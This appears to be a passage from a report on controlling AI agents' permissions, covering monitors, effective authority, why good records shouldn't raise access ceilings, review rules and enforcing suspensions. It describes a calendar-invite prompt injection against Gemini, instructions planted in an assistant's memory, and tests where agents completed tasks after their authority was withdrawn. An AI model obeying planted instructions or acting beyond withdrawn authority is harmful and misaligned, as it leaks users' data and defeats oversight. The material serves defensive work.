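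The second assumption is the hard one to satisfy. In an example from the appendix, an agent's software reloads its settings and gains a network tool, but the monitor receives no notice. When the agent then runs a routine test, the monitor admits it as a permitted local test, even though its output now goes to an outside server. A firm should therefore find out early whether its gate receives notice of changes.

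The scheme is a formal model with no deployment results. Nobody has measured how often real grants go stale under it or how often it would suspend an agent for something harmless.

### When several tools act jointly

The appendix defines an agent's effective authority as everything it can achieve by chaining permitted actions:

A(S, L) = all effects that some finite sequence of actions can produce from state S, where the active grant L permits each action.

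This resembles Spera's closure, but it starts from the agent's actual state instead of hand-written rules. Nobody can compute it exactly for an agent with a shell, since that would require predicting what any program will eventually do. The monitor therefore has to check that a larger set, one certain to contain A(S, L), stays within what the grant allows. Because that set is larger, the monitor will sometimes refuse a safe agent.

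Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rule out a leak made up of permitted steps. The theorem limits effects one at a time, and the ceiling may allow both reading the payroll folder and sending a message. They recommend adding data-flow labels for confidentiality. The firm could also treat the leak itself as an effect and leave it out of the ceiling, but someone would have to write a rule to detect it, like the eighth rule for the office assistant.

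The list of permitted changes has a similar weakness. An agent might add a software package and later edit a settings file, and these changes might together open a route to the network even though both are on the list. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and consider it the main problem their scheme leaves unsolved. A reviewer should therefore recalculate everything the agent can now do, because checking only the latest change would miss such a route.

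### Why a good record doesn't raise the ceiling

Guidance for companies often recommends giving an agent more freedom as it proves reliable. Suppose the firm lets the assistant email anyone once the manager has sent 50 of its drafts unchanged. An outsider who has planted an instruction in the assistant's memory only has to wait until then. In the long run, the rule protects the firm from that outsider no better than letting the assistant email anyone from the first day.

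Zhang and Zhang prove a general version of this. If an agent can produce all the evidence it needs to move up, their analysis can't guarantee any limit below the highest level the agent can reach. A lower limit holds only if moving up depends on something the agent can't produce itself, such as an independent test or a person's signature.

A clean record is also weak evidence of how an assistant handles attacks, because most of it comes from days without one. An assistant with the 1% monthly chance of a leak used earlier would get through a year without leaking about 89% of the time, compared with about 99% for one with a 0.1% chance. A clean year is therefore almost as likely for the first assistant as for the second, even though the first is ten times as likely to leak in a given month.

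There is still a good case for widening access. An agent that never gets more than its initial permissions either can't finish some of its work or asks for approval so often that people stop reading its requests. Shajari argues that authority should shrink when old evidence stops applying, and recover and grow when new evidence supports it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step, but also interrupt it more often. They may have replaced approval with more useful attention, though the finding covers only what users do, not whether it is safe.

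The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Shajari also keeps authority under a declared ceiling, and Zhang and Zhang accept good performance as a reason to use more of what the ceiling allows. Zhang and Zhang object only to letting performance itself raise the ceiling. The manager can always set a higher one, and may reasonably consider the assistant's record when doing so, because it is decent evidence about ordinary mistakes. Fifty correct totals are a fair reason to let the assistant send the accountant a total in a fixed format, but little reason to let it email strangers. OpenAI suggests considering wider access as teams gain evidence that the limits work, which is a better test than whether the agent has behaved well so far.

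Firms give employees more access after a trial period, but this practice is harder to justify for an agent. A new payroll clerk also has professional obligations and a job to lose, and Shajari points out that some of these restraints have no straightforward equivalent for an agent. The assistant's provider may also have replaced the model that earned the good record, whereas the clerk who gets the access is the same person who passed the trial.

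An agent's access tends to rise even under a fixed ceiling, because evidence accumulates and nothing makes the agent give access back. Zhang and Zhang suggest withdrawing any access the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. This reduces everyday exposure, but an agent that earned access once can earn it again. Time-limited grants, which OpenAI recommends over standing ones, give firmer protection if a person has to renew them.

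### Adding a calendar

OpenAI tells security managers to set an "expansion gate". Before increasing an agent's reach, their firm should write down how the agent could plausibly fail or how an attacker could abuse it, what can influence its decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval. The firm should also confirm that it can still monitor the agent and recover from mistakes.

Suppose the manager wants to give the assistant a sixth grant, access to a calendar. Outsiders can write to the calendar by sending invitations, and the assistant can invite other people. The number of combinations to check rises from 26 to 57, because the calendar can join any one of the five existing grants or any of their 26 combinations. The number of unsafe ones depends on what the calendar contains and what the assistant can do with it. These counts treat memory as both private data and untrusted input:

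| Sixth grant | Kinds of access | New unsafe pairs | Unsafe combinations of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar with nothing confidential, can invite people | Untrusted input, outbound channel | 1+6, 2+6, 3+6 | 48 |
| Manager's own calendar, can invite people | All three | 1+6, 2+6, 3+6, 4+6, 5+6 | 51 |
| Manager's own calendar, can't invite people | Private data, untrusted input | 4+6, 5+6 | 44 |

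In the first row, the calendar is dangerous when combined with payroll, incoming email or memory, since each supplies the private data it lacks. In the second, the calendar is unsafe alone, so every combination that includes it is unsafe too. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes an attack of this kind, which the security company Miggo discovered. An outsider hid instructions in the description of a calendar event and invited the target. The instructions could then lead Gemini to summarise the target's private meetings in a new event, which leaked them. Google has since patched the flaw, according to the OECD's *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposes Private Calendar Data* (2026). A careful reviewer could have found this danger by looking at the calendar grant alone.

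The third row is the best choice. Google offers calendar access both with and without invitations. The calendar action in Google's *Extend the assistant with actions* takes a list of email addresses to invite, while *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* states that the Gemini app can't invite people. If the assistant can't send invitations and outsiders can't see the events it creates, the calendar has the same labels as incoming email. The assistant can then use payroll, email, memory and the calendar together without having an outbound channel.

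If the manager needs help inviting people to two weeks of audit meetings, the firm could let the assistant send invitations for those two weeks and have the manager approve each one. When this permission expires, the firm should also clear any notes the assistant made from outsiders' invitations.

### Which changes need a review

Zhang and Zhang sort changes into six classes: the model and its instructions, the tools, delegation to subagents, the stage of the task, outside text that becomes lasting input, and the safeguards themselves. They leave the response to the terms of each grant. For the office assistant, the firm could use these rules:

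| Response | Changes |
|---|---|
| Let it pass | The firm removes a grant. The manager types a preference into memory. An update repairs a tool without adding an action, a data source or a destination. |
| Recalculate before the new access works | A tool gains any action, including one that reads. Memory or a folder receives a new kind of data. The assistant starts using a subagent. Its task moves from drafting to sending. |
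| Suspend the assistant | Someone switches to a model that the firm hasn't approved. Someone weakens the approval settings, the logs or the monitor. The assistant installs a tool or edits its own instructions. A credential turns up that isn't in the inventory. |

Removing a grant can go through without another review because every subset of a safe set is safe. A new version of an approved model doesn't change the closure, so the firm doesn't need to recalculate it but should repeat its tests with planted attacks. The firm also has reason to repeat these tests on a schedule, because providers may change a model without announcing it.

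Browser makers have long sorted extension updates by whether they need new approval. Chromium's *Extension Permissions* explains that if an extension's new version needs more privilege than the user has granted, Chrome disables it until the user accepts. Additions that Chrome treats as harmless, such as storage, pass without a warning. An agent's nearest equivalent to storage is persistent memory, which shouldn't pass so easily. Chrome also keeps a record of old grants, so an extension can drop a permission and take it back later without asking. When an agent regains a permission, a firm should recalculate the agent's combined access, because its other grants may have changed in between.

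Suspension can drive users away. Maddock's *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* reports losing that many within days, compared with about 700 uninstalls on an average day. On GitHub, an app keeps working with its old permissions until the account's owner approves the new ones. The firm should likewise keep the assistant running whenever it can hold back the new action separately, and suspend the whole assistant only when the change affects everything it does.

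### Making a suspension take effect

OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and withdrawing its authority are separate steps. A stopped task may leave behind a token that still works, and cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that subagents may keep running after someone shuts down the agent that started them.

The firm also can't rely on the assistant to check whether it still has permission. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes tests in which agents' authority changed partway through a task. When the agents had a tool for checking their status, a GPT model used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. The other models checked in at most half their runs, and their behaviour changed little.

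The check therefore belongs in the software that carries out the action. Shajari proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority. If an agent queues an order under version 41 and its authority then shrinks, the number becomes 42, and the software at the end of the queue rejects the order as out of date. Shajari tested this only with simulated trading, but the same check would suit the office assistant. If the manager approves an email on Friday to go out on Monday, and over the weekend the firm withdraws the assistant's permission to send email, the email shouldn't go out.
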